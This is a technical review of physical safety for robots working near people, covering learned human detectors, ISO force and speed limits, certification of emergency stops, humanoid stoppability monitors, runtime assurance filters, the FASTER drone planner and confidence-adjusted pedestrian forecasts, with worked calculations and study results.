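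| What the network outputs | Longest delay | Person's movement in that time | Largest position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.77 m |
| The person's outline | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.42 m |
| The positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m |
| The outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m |

Adding the last two columns gives 1.36, 1.31, 0.69 and 1.45 metres. The network with the smallest position error would need the longest distance, because it is also the slowest.

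The error figures provide less safety margin than they appear to. Bricher and Müller calculated them as the average error plus one standard deviation, so if the errors were normally distributed, about one in six would be larger. The box detector also missed people entirely in certain poses, and the formula has no term to account for people the sensor doesn't detect.

### Limiting force

Power and force limiting still works when a sensor misses someone, as long as the arm never moves fast enough to injure them.

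A simple model of a collision gives the permitted speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses, *m_r* and *m_h*, with the soft tissue between them acting as a spring of stiffness *k*. When the spring is most compressed, the energy of their relative motion has gone into it:

½*μv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), where *μ* = *m_r·m_h*/(*m_r* + *m_h*)

The highest speed that keeps the force below a limit *F* is therefore *v* = *F*/√(*μk*). Suppose an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg hits a hand of 0.6 kg, the stiffness is 75,000 N/m and the limit is 140 N. The arm may then move at 0.68 m/s. If the hand is against a table and cannot move away, *μ* becomes the arm's full 10 kg, and the permitted speed drops to 0.16 m/s. Even that speed may be too high, because the motors may keep pushing after the impact. The standard therefore sets separate limits for transient contact, where the body part can recoil,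 and quasi-static contact, where the robot traps it.

Pressure matters as well as force. A force of 140 newtons produces 35 N/cm² on a flat pad of 4 cm², but 2,800 N/cm² on a screwdriver blade of 0.05 cm². If the pressure limit were 200 N/cm², the blade could press with at most 10 newtons, and the permitted speed for the free hand would fall from 0.68 to about 0.05 m/s. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper can therefore be dangerous with a screwdriver. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" for this reason, and only a complete application, with its tool, workpiece and task, can qualify as collaborative. The standard's introduction gives the example of a hot metal bolt, which is a small load but harmful, and a box of tissues, which is larger but harmless.

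Installers have to measure these effects because they depend on the arm, its pose and its tool. Bricher and Müller ran a robot arm into a force gauge at five speeds, ten times each. The arm was set to stop once the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. They compared the readings with the force and pressure thresholds in ISO/TS 15066, using the stricter ones for trapped body parts, and arrived at these speeds for their screwdriving task:

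| Body part | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Skull, forehead, lower legs | 50 mm/s |
| Hands, lower arms, upper arms, chest | 100 mm/s |
| Thighs | 200 mm/s |

An arm that always moves at 50 mm/s is within the limit for every body part and needs no detector. Bricher and Müller's system set the speed according to the closest body part, which lets the robot move faster but makes safety depend on identifying that part correctly. If the network misclassified a head as a thigh, the arm could hit it at four times the permitted speed, with sixteen times the energy.

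### Safety ratings and learned detectors

A sensor that protects people needs a safety rating. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* how engineers at their company, Siemens, rate an emergency stop. The engineers divide the stop into three parts, which detect the danger, decide what to do and cut the power. For each part, they calculate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour from how long the components are expected to last, whether they are duplicated, what share of faults the system can detect in itself, and how well it prevents a single cause from disabling both duplicates. The result corresponds to a performance level from a to e, with e the highest.

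The Siemens example reaches level e with a total of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 136 million hours. Its last part is a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power. Engineers know how such switches wear out, the system checks each one, and if one sticks, the other still works.

A light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when anything blocks one of them, suits such a calculation. It does not classify objects, so it cannot misclassify a person as Uber's software did in Tempe, but it also stops the robot for a stray box.

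A neural network can fail to recognise a crouching worker even when no part is worn and the computer is working perfectly, so no self-test reports a fault. Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 approaching people, and people approach ten times an hour. It would miss one person every 100 hours on average, more than a million times the failure rate in the Siemens example. Adding a second detector with the same miss rate and completely independent errors would reduce this to one miss every 100,000 hours, still more than a thousand times the Siemens rate.

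A developer could try to prove a much lower rate by testing, but matching the Siemens figure at 95% confidence would take about 400 million hours without a dangerous miss. The result would apply only to clothing, lighting and postures like those in the test. Bricher and Müller do not claim their system is certified, and they list certification, fail-safe behaviour and checks between several cameras as future work.

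### The cost of fixed margins

Bricher and Müller also measured how much caution slows the work. Their robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person approached, worked on the same block, and then moved on to other tasks nearby. They compared a fixed slow speed with sensors that allowed the robot to move faster while the person was far enough away.

| Method | Time per cycle | Cycles per hour |
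|---|---|---|
| Slowest permitted speed throughout | 35.1 s | 103 |
| Laser scanner | 27.0 s | 133 |
| Best neural network | 22.8 s | 158 |

Each cycle took 54% longer at the fixed worst-case speed than with the best network. The laser scanner, an established industrial safety device, eliminated about two thirds of that difference, so a factory can recover most of the lost time without a learned detector. Distinguishing people and their body parts could save the remaining 4.2 seconds, if someone can certify a system that does it. The experiment involved one person and one task, with ten repetitions per method, so the size of the gain elsewhere is uncertain.

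The network that outlines each body part worked best, even though it was the slowest. The network that locates joints had almost the same average speed, but its cycle times varied three times as much. It also worked less well when something hid part of the person, and the robot then slowed down.

These needless slowdowns only waste time. An arm bolted to the floor won't be hit from behind when it stops for no reason, as a car might be. Factories can therefore let their sensors stop the robot on very weak evidence, unless stopping is itself dangerous.

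### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it falls if an emergency stop cuts the power while it is walking. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models now weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg). When the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, over 4,000 times the energy of the arm that could safely press a hand against a table. Limiting the force of the robot's movements does not reduce the energy of the fall.

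The humanoid must therefore stop under power and then keep its balance, which requires its sensors, motors and control software. Ding and colleagues call this difference from ordinary machines the fail-passive gap. The safety function as a whole cannot get a rating because the balancing software has no known failure rate, unlike the two switches it replaces in the Siemens example.

To locate the gap, they put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. When something interrupts the curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless command to stop and stand. They estimate that this takes about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, including up to 1.0 second for the robot itself to stop. The estimate allows 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, which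 would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

At 1.6 m/s a person walks 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.3 seconds. Both distances are longer than the short side of the work area, even before allowing for the robot walking toward the person. The robot can't just stop more sharply, because stopping too abruptly can topple it. If the stop command arrives while the robot is standing on one leg, it has to finish the step.

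Ding and colleagues interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but the failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The team has not yet measured stopping distances at different speeds.

### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop

Sometimes a humanoid is moving too fast or leaning too far to stop upright. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained two networks to recognise this. One estimates the probability that a stop will succeed, based on the outcomes of simulated stops. The other gives a danger score based on the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot attempts to stop upright only if both outputs have been favourable for five readings in a row (a tenth of a second). Otherwise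 its motors only damp joint movement while it goes down.

In simulated stops similar to those used in training, a robot that always tried to stop upright failed in 797 of 16,161 cases. The networks approved only 31 of these failures, but they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If the robot falls after every rejected stop, it falls in 2,288 cases instead of 797. The rule then reduces harm only if a damped fall does less than about a third as much harm as a failed stop. Long and colleagues did not try to design a good fall, and they describe the damping as a basic fallback that others could replace.

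The networks did worse on unfamiliar movements. In nearly 180,000 simulated stops that started from recorded human motions, the robot stayed upright in 96.4%, but the combined estimate classified 18.5% of the failed stops as safe. The researchers also tested five motions on a real G1, 30 times each. The robot failed 28 of the 30 trials on the hardest motion and one to three trials on each of the three easiest. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the networks' own outputs, which makes this a weak test of those networks.

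*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prediction earlier, in a monitor that runs throughout the task and triggers a stop before the robot enters a state from which it could not stop safely. To train the monitor, the researchers recorded a G1 carrying objects from a conveyor and simulated an emergency stop from many moments in each recording. Most unsafe cases were collisions, not falls. The stop moves the arms to a fixed posture without regard to the surroundings, so they can hit something. Cruise's robotaxi also caused harm during a manoeuvre meant to make it safe.

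Floor friction also matters. When Sun and colleagues raised it in simulation, the monitor's accuracy on unsafe states unexpectedly fell from 89% to 75%. The robot's feet no longer slid a little during a hard stop, and it tipped over them in ways the monitor had not been trained on.

At its most cautious setting, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation, but it would also have stopped the robot in 38% of safe states. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, a level on another scale of safety ratings. That is too generous, because the monitor recognised 94% of unsafe states in five new runs on the real robot, and because a percentage of correct predictions is not a probability of dangerous failure per hour. Ding and two other Siemens researchers co-wrote the paper with Sun, but in a later paper they and a colleague conclude that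 such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not provide the evidence needed for certification.

### The standard for balancing robots

Existing standards leave out mobile industrial robots that balance actively, according to a proposal for a new standard from BSI, the British standards body. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry.

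ISO is filling this gap with ISO 25785-1, which is now a committee draft. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the standard covers any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only where the public has no access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. A second part will cover integrating the robots into workplaces.

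Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that work on the standard formally began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries (*"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026). She expects publication around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt it in Europe.

Until then, manufacturers have to find their own solutions. The founder of the German company Neura told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid is designed to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, to collapse onto itself instead of toppling outward. The American manufacturer Agility already has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage in a car-parts factory.

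## Planners and filters that always keep a safe stop available

A humanoid robot needs a learned monitor to estimate whether it can still stop, and the monitor is sometimes wrong. Drones and wheeled robots move in simpler ways, so engineers can often calculate a safe stop in advance. They can then require that the robot enter a new state only if it already has a safe way out.

Two designs apply this rule. The drone planner FASTER computes a complete stopping path before each stretch of fast flight, while a filter based on a control barrier function corrects commands one at a time as the robot moves. Both have mathematical proofs of safety, which assume that the robot's information is right or wrong by no more than a known amount.

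### A simple controller behind a complex one

The rule comes from factory automation, where companies avoided updating their control software because a single bug could halt production. The usual protection was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it and the upgrade had no effect, but if they upgraded two, a faulty new version could take control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented a design called Simplex that made updates safer.

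Simplex instead pairs the complex new controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The two can give different commands as long as both keep the machine within its safety limits. The simple controller takes over if the complex one pushes the machine toward those limits. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to put any bug they liked into the control software, and reported that the changes could improve the pendulum's performance but not degrade it.

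Engineers now call this approach runtime assurance. The filter in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) predicts the state that the complex controller's next command would produce. If that state is safe, the filter passes the command unchanged; otherwise, it substitutes a backup command.

The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, had first called for a recovery at 12,500 feet. The system acted later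 because runtime assurance intervenes only near the edge of the safe set, which contains the states from which the backup can still keep the machine out of danger.

The safe set therefore excludes inevitable collision states, even before the machine has hit anything. The backup must also end in a state the machine can maintain indefinitely. A car or a hovering drone can stay still, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a clear circle to fly, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit.

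With this arrangement, engineers need to verify only the backup and the switching rule, even if the complex controller is a neural network that nobody can verify. But the complex controller can operate only in states from which the backup can recover, so a weak backup makes the robot overly cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge this set of states for mobile robots by switching among several trusted controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the complex controller had been trained by imitation.

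### One planning cycle

A drone flying through an unmapped building can divide the space around it into cells and label each one free, occupied or unknown, based on what its camera has seen. The cautious method is to plan only through free cells and end every plan at rest inside them. This is slow because the drone has to brake early to stop by the end of a short plan. Treating unknown cells as free allows faster flight but may lead the drone into a hidden obstacle.

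Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *FASTER*, compute a trajectory of each kind in every planning cycle:

1. The planner picks a starting point *A* slightly ahead of the drone on its current path. Planning takes time, so *A* is where the drone will be after about 1.25 times the length of the previous cycle.
2. It computes a fast trajectory from *A* toward the goal through free and unknown cells, avoiding occupied ones.
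3. It finds where this trajectory enters unknown space, then moves back along it to *R*, the last point from which the drone could brake in time.
4. It computes a backup trajectory from *R* that comes to rest in free cells. This may turn away from the route to the goal.
5. The drone commits to the fast trajectory from *A* to *R*, followed by the backup.

Suppose the previous cycle took 80 milliseconds, the drone is flying at 6 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², and unknown space begins 8 metres beyond *A*. *A* is then 0.6 metres ahead of the drone, which covers that distance in 100 milliseconds. Braking takes *v*²/(2*a*) = 3 metres, so *R* is 5 metres beyond *A*. The drone takes 0.8 seconds to fly from *A* to *R*, enough for about ten more cycles. Usually the camera reveals more space in the meantime, a new plan replaces the old one, and the drone never flies the backup.

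The drone keeps its previous commitment, which still ends at rest, if the planner cannot find one of the two trajectories or runs out of time, or if the stretch from *A* to *R* turns out to cross unknown space. Keeping the old commitment protects the drone from a weakness in the formula for *R*, which ignores the time that braking takes to build up. If the drone's deceleration can change by at most 20 m/s³, the stop in the example takes 3.9 metres instead of 3. The planner may then find no backup from *R*, but the drone still has the old one.

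Tordesillas and colleagues prove by induction that the drone never commits to a path through an obstacle, assuming that nothing in the world moves and the map has no errors. The first committed path lies entirely in free space. Each later cycle either commits to a new path in free space or keeps the old one, which is still free because nothing has moved.

### Flights with and without the backup

In a simulated corner, FASTER reached 6.02 m/s on the stretch the drone would actually fly, about a fifth faster than the 5.06 m/s reached by a planner restricted to free cells. Both planners guarantee that a safe stop stays available. FASTER needs more computing because it solves two trajectory problems in each cycle. On the drone's own computer, at least three quarters of the attempts at each problem took under 32 milliseconds.

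To measure what the backup contributes, the researchers hid an obstacle behind a corner and removed the backup from some of the simulated flights:

| Maximum speed | Flights without a crash, with backup | Flights without a crash, no backup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 m/s | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 8 m/s | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At 4 m/s the drone had time to replan after it discovered the obstacle, so the backup made no difference. At 8 m/s the difference is too large to be chance. But five flights without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The proof is stronger evidence that the backup is safe, provided its assumptions hold.

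The team also compared FASTER with its own earlier planner. In ten simulated forests, FASTER cut the average flight time from 61 seconds to 29. In a simulated office, it cut the time from 30 seconds to 21, although the drone flew slightly further because it entered a room and had to turn back.

Real drones then made six flights among poles and cardboard structures, with a top speed of 7.8 m/s (28 km/h). An earlier version of the work, *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and How, 2019), had reported 3.6 m/s. The later flights used a space twice as large, which may account for some of the increase. A wheeled robot using the same planner reached its own top speed of about 2 m/s. In one run it drove into a dead end whose far end was out of its camera's view, turned round and found another way.

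The real drones built their maps with an onboard camera, but external motion-capture cameras helped measure their position. The flights therefore did not test what happens when a drone's own position estimate drifts. Tordesillas and colleagues leave map uncertainty, moving obstacles and onboard positioning to future work.

### Slowing down before a wall

A control barrier function can correct a single command without planning a whole path. It is a formula *h* that assigns a number to every state of the robot, and the safe set consists of the states where *h* ≥ 0. The robot may reduce *h*, but only at a limited rate:

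d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The designer chooses the constant *γ*. When *h* is large, the robot may approach danger quickly. The permitted rate shrinks with *h* and reaches zero at *h* = 0, so the robot cannot leave the safe set. The filter takes the planner's command *u_d* and finds the command *u* that minimises (*u* − *u_d*)² while meeting the condition. It therefore changes the planner's command only as much as necessary, whereas a Simplex switch would hand control to the backup.

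The simplest case is a slow robot at a distance *d* from a wall, whose speed *u* toward the wall can change almost instantly. Let *h* = *d*. Since *d* shrinks at the rate *u*, the condition becomes *u* ≤ *γd*. With *γ* = 1 per second and a planner that commands 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 1 metre away. It limits the speed to 0.5 m/s at half a metre and to 0.1 m/s at 10 centimetres. The robot gets ever closer to the wall without touching it. Covering the distance from 1 metre to 10 centimetres takes 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds at a constant 1 m/s. A larger *γ* would save time by letting the robot slow down later.

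A robot with momentum cannot use distance alone, because it may be a metre from the wall and moving too fast to stop. Hobbs and colleagues work through this case with a formula equivalent to

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

This is the gap minus the braking distance, so the safe set contains exactly the states from which the robot can stop. If *u* is now the robot's acceleration, the barrier condition works out as *u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1). For a robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s², with *γ* = 1 per second:

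| Distance to wall | *h* | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | Accelerating at up to 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | Keeping its speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 1 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

The calculation depends on the brakes performing as expected. At 2 m/s and 1 metre from the wall, the robot is just inside the safe set. If a slippery floor halves its braking to 1 m/s², it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s even though the filter applies full braking. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from that model. Engineers can use the weakest plausible braking rate instead, but the robot then slows down earlier on every approach, even on dry floors.

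### When the position estimate is wrong

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the distance to the wall. If the slow robot's estimate is 0.4 metres too high, the filter still calculates a gap of 0.4 metres when the robot touches the wall, and allows a speed of 0.4 m/s. The robot collides even though the filter applied its rule correctly to the estimate.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the condition to cover every position the robot could really be in. If the estimate can be wrong by at most *ε*, the command must satisfy

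d*h*/d*t* − *ε*(*L*₁ + *L*₂·|*u*|) ≥ −*γh*

The filter calculates *h* and its rate of change from the estimated state. *L*₁ and *L*₂ measure how much the original condition can change when the state shifts slightly. The term with |*u*| is there because a command's effect may depend on the state, in which case an error in the estimated state matters more when the command is larger.

In the wall example, *L*₁ equals *γ* and *L*₂ is zero, so the permitted speed becomes *γ*(*d* − *ε*), where *d* is the estimated distance. With *ε* = 0.4 metres, the robot stops when *d* is 0.4 metres. Its real distance from the wall is then 0.4 metres if the estimate is accurate, zero if it is 0.4 metres too high, and 0.8 metres if it is 0.4 metres too low. The guarantee therefore makes 0.4 metres of space unusable even on runs where the estimate is perfect.

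Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance itself. They defined the safe set by the vehicle's tilt and tilt rate. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt angle, the plain filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside.

In a second test, a model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a virtual camera. The plain filter failed again, and the largest estimation error was 0.183. The robust filter kept the robot safe, although the largest error in that run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2. The theorem did not guarantee safety at that moment, because it requires every error to be within the bound. The researchers also use the condition to specify training data. Where the robot can tolerate only a small error, the perception model needs more examples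 from nearby states.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later combined the robust condition with a backup trajectory and tested the combination on a real Segway. To brake, a Segway must first roll forward for a moment to tip itself back. The filter therefore simulates the next second under a simple balancing controller, 250 times a second, and allows only commands that keep this recovery possible.

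The researchers drove the Segway at 1 m/s toward a limit 2 metres from its starting position. The Segway estimated its position with a camera, and the researchers set *ε* at 0.4 metres after comparing the estimates with motion-capture measurements. With the plain filter, the real Segway crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, but its estimated position stayed inside throughout, so the filter could not have detected the violation from its position data. With the robust filter, both the real and estimated positions stayed inside.

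This demonstrates the method in one simple scenario, with an error bound measured on the same robot. A featureless floor or poor light could produce larger errors than the motion-capture tests did. If an error exceeds the bound, the guarantee fails, but the margin still reduces the harm. In the wall example, with a bound of 0.4 metres and an overestimate of 0.6 metres, the robot would reach the wall at 0.2 m/s, instead of 0.6 m/s with the plain filter. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can also set a bound from recorded errors, but that bound can fail too when conditions change.

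Too large a bound can leave the robot with no permitted command at all. Suppose it is between two walls with 0.3 metres free on each side, and *ε* is 0.4 metres. The condition for the left wall requires it to move right at 0.1 m/s or more, and the condition for the right wall requires it to move left at 0.1 m/s or more. A plain filter would let it stay where it is. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) argues more generally that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even where an ordinary one does, and proposes a different robust condition. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts the strength of that condition while the robot drives, and reports that a tracked robot with uncertain position estimates stayed safe outdoors.

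Dean and colleagues also describe a version of the filter that can break the condition at a penalty, so that it always has an answer. A robot between two close walls could then stand still. But this version no longer strictly enforces safety, and an engineer would have to check how often and by how much it breaks the condition.

### A margin that varies by place

A fixed bound has to cover the place where the robot's position estimate is worst, so the robot keeps the same wide margin where its estimate is good. In a master's thesis at TU Delft, van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, varies the margin from place to place. The method, CALM-CBF, changes three things:

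- **The error bound.** The perception system supplies a bound for the robot's current surroundings, so the margin shrinks where sensors cover the area well.
- **The sensitivity.** The standard method uses the highest values of *L*₁ and *L*₂ found anywhere in the workspace. CALM-CBF divides the workspace into cells, samples the sensitivity within each, and uses only cells the robot could reach in its next two control steps.
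- **The risk level.** When the robot stops making progress near an obstacle, a supervisor ignores the highest sampled sensitivities, which narrows the margin, and lowers the speed limit. When the robot has more room and is moving again, the supervisor reverses both changes.

Van Dolderen compared three filters in simulation. A square robot with sides of 1 metre had to pass through a row of six openings between 1.75 and 2.50 metres wide, or cross a cluttered area. Each filter ran three times in each setting, 18 runs in all. The table lists the free space each filter needed beyond the robot's own diagonal of 1.41 metres:

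| Filter | Openings | Clutter | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst-case margin | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | No |
| Local error bound only | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | No |
| CALM-CBF | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | Yes |

None of the runs ended in a collision. CALM-CBF cut the required space by about two thirds, and more than four fifths of that reduction came from the local error bound alone. The other 7 to 11 centimetres of the reduction still made the difference between the robot arriving and not arriving. The 0.34-metre figure for the row of openings is the clearance of the narrowest opening (1.75 − 1.41), so the robot might have fitted through a tighter gap.

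The extra freedom weakens the guarantee. Van Dolderen proves worst-case safety only when the filter uses the highest sensitivity sampled in the cells within reach (the 100th percentile). In a run with the default settings, the filter used about the 93rd percentile on average, so the proof did not apply for at least part of the run. The supervisor also lowers the percentile in tight gaps, where too small a margin is most likely to cause a collision. The lower speed limit makes such a collision less severe, but the proof still does not apply.

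The local error bound equals three standard deviations of the assumed noise, which the thesis treats as covering 99.7% of errors. At 50 independent estimates a second, an error would still exceed such a bound about once every seven seconds. These errors matter little in the simulation, because the next estimate is usually better and the robot has moved only a few centimetres. A constant error like the 0.4 metres in the wall example is more dangerous, because it pushes the robot the same way at every step. The experiments did not test this case, since the simulated noise was random and centred on the true position.

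More noise also removed the benefit. The robot reached its goal when the noise had a maximum standard deviation of 0.10 metres, but at 0.15 and 0.20 metres it got stuck in front of an opening that was wide enough for it. Researchers who work on robots in crowds call a similar outcome the freezing robot problem. CALM-CBF can remove caution that a good position estimate makes unnecessary, but a robot with a poor estimate needs better sensors or a wider opening to get through.

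In the cluttered area, the CALM-CBF filter was active 77% of the time and the fixed-margin filter 83%. A robot that is corrected for most of its trip relies on the filter for ordinary driving, so errors in the filter's assumptions affect most of the trip. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is meant to add confidence in a system and cannot replace confidence in its main controller.

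### Space that only looks free

FASTER's backup may use only cells the camera has seen to be free, so unseen space counts as possibly occupied. A filter that calculates *h* only from detected obstacles lacks this protection and would let the robot drive toward any obstacle it hasn't detected. Engineers can correct this by treating the edge of unknown space as an obstacle, but the robot then has to slow down for every blind corner.

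Neither design helps if the sensor registers an obstacle, such as a pane of glass, as free space. An error bound on the robot's position does not cover this mistake and would not have prevented the Tempe crash. A barrier filter using the predictions of Uber's software would not have braked until Herzberg was already entering the car's lane.

The assumption that free space stays free also fails when people are moving. In the planning example, the drone is committed for about 1.8 seconds, 0.8 to reach *R* and 1.0 to brake. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.9 metres in that time and could step into the drone's stopping place. To rule this out, the planner would have to exclude all space within 2.9 metres of a person or a doorway, which would leave the drone almost nowhere to fly in a corridor 3 metres wide. A smaller exclusion zone requires predicting where people will walk, and the safety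 of the stop then depends on how good that prediction is.

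## Robots that widen their forecasts when people surprise them

The safety rule for factory robots assumes that anyone may walk straight at the machine at 1.6 m/s, so the robot doesn't need to predict where people will go. This requires more space than a corridor or a shop has available, so many mobile robots forecast each person's path instead. A forecast lets the robot pass close to someone who is clearly heading elsewhere, but it can be overconfident. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) programmed a four-rotor drone to compare each movement a person makes with its forecast and to widen the forecast when the two disagree.

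### A forecast with adjustable confidence

The drone's model assumes that people tend to choose movements that bring them nearer a goal, such as a door. Each possible movement *u* gets a score *Q*(*u*), which is minus the length of the step and minus the distance that would then remain to the goal. The probability that the person chooses *u* is

P(*u*) = exp(*β·Q*(*u*)) / Σ exp(*β·Q*(*u′*))

The sum covers every movement the person could make. If *β* is zero, all movements are equally likely. If *β* is large, the person almost always takes the most direct step.

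Researchers traditionally call *β* the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how well the robot's model currently explains the person's behavior. Someone who walks around a puddle is behaving sensibly, but a robot that doesn't know about the puddle cannot predict the detour.

The robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of *β* and updates them after every observed movement with Bayes' rule:

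new P(*β*) ∝ P(observed movement, given *β*) × old P(*β*)

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose *β* can be only 0.1 or 5, the person takes one-metre steps, and the goal is far ahead. A step forward brings the goal a metre nearer, a step sideways leaves the distance almost unchanged, and a step back adds a metre. With *β* = 5, the formula gives a 98.7% chance of a step forward and a 0.7% chance of a step to the left. With *β* = 0.1, the chances are 28% and 25%.

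The robot starts with equal probabilities for the two values. The person takes three steps toward the goal and then turns left:

| Observed so far | Probability that *β* = 5 | Next step forward | Next step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 63% | 13% |
| Three steps forward | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Then one step left | 55% | 67% | 12% |
| Then a second step left | 3% | 30% | 24% |

The robot looks further ahead by applying the same probabilities repeatedly, which gives a map of where the person might be at each future moment. Before the turn, the forecast gives a 95% chance that the next two steps will both be forward. After the person's second step to the left, that chance falls to 10%, and the forecast covers the floor on every side of the person.

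The robot can estimate the person's goal in the same way. It assigns a probability to each combination of a *β* value and a known destination, so a person who turns from one known destination toward another won't necessarily seem unpredictable.

### From the forecast to a flight path

The planner checks each point of a possible path against the map for that moment. It rejects the point if the chance of a collision there exceeds 1%.

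The drone may also stray from its path. To save time, the planner treats the drone as a point that can change velocity instantly, but the real drone has to tilt before it can accelerate and may meet wind. FaSTrack, an earlier method by members of the same group, accounts for this difference by computing two things before the flight: a controller for following planned paths and a box around the planned position. The real drone is certain to stay inside this box as long as disturbances stay within an assumed limit.

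The planner therefore checks the whole box for collisions. Fisac and colleagues counted a collision whenever the drone entered a square with 0.3-metre sides centred on the person. If the FaSTrack box were 0.2 metres wide, the planner would add up the probabilities of the person being at each position in a square with 0.5-metre sides around the drone's planned position. The result is a probability because the planner forecasts the person's movement in probabilities, although it uses a worst-case bound for the tracking error.

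The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so a path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments passes the check, although its total risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, but argue that the drone keeps replanning and can correct its path as the estimated risk rises. Replanning helps only while the drone still has time to move away, and their drone was limited to 0.25 m/s in each direction while the person walked at about 1 m/s.

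### Forty-eight recorded walks

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adjustable forecast with two fixed ones, a confident forecast with *β* = 10 and an uncertain one with *β* = 0.05.

When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones kept similar distances from them and took similar times. In another set of walks, people had to go around a coffee spill that the drones had no information about. The confident drone held its course and came dangerously close to the people. The adjustable drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than either fixed drone. In the last set, people visited two known goals and then walked to an unknown one. The three drones kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

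Surprisingly, the uncertain drone also came closer to people at the spill than the adjustable one did. A likely reason is that a low *β* describes someone who picks a new direction at random at every step and so tends to stay near the same place. A real person who leaves the predicted path usually keeps walking in the new direction. In the example above, a forecast with *β* = 0.1 gives only a 0.4% probability to four steps left in a row. That is below the planner's limit, so the drone could plan to be at the spot the person is walking toward. A wide forecast can therefore still leave out dangerous paths that a worst-case forecast would include.

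The simulation replayed people's recorded walks, so they could not respond to the drone, which matches the model's assumption that people ignore it. The team also flew a small real drone around one person, but the comparison comes from simulation. The method's guarantee depends on the forecast probabilities being right, and sixteen walks in each setting are too few to verify a 1% risk.

### The freezing robot problem

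Widening a forecast leaves a robot less space to move through. The drone's flight area was a square with sides of 3.66 metres. If the forecast for one person spread evenly over that area, any square within it with sides of 0.5 metres would hold 1.9% of the probability, which is enough for the planner to reject every point in the area.

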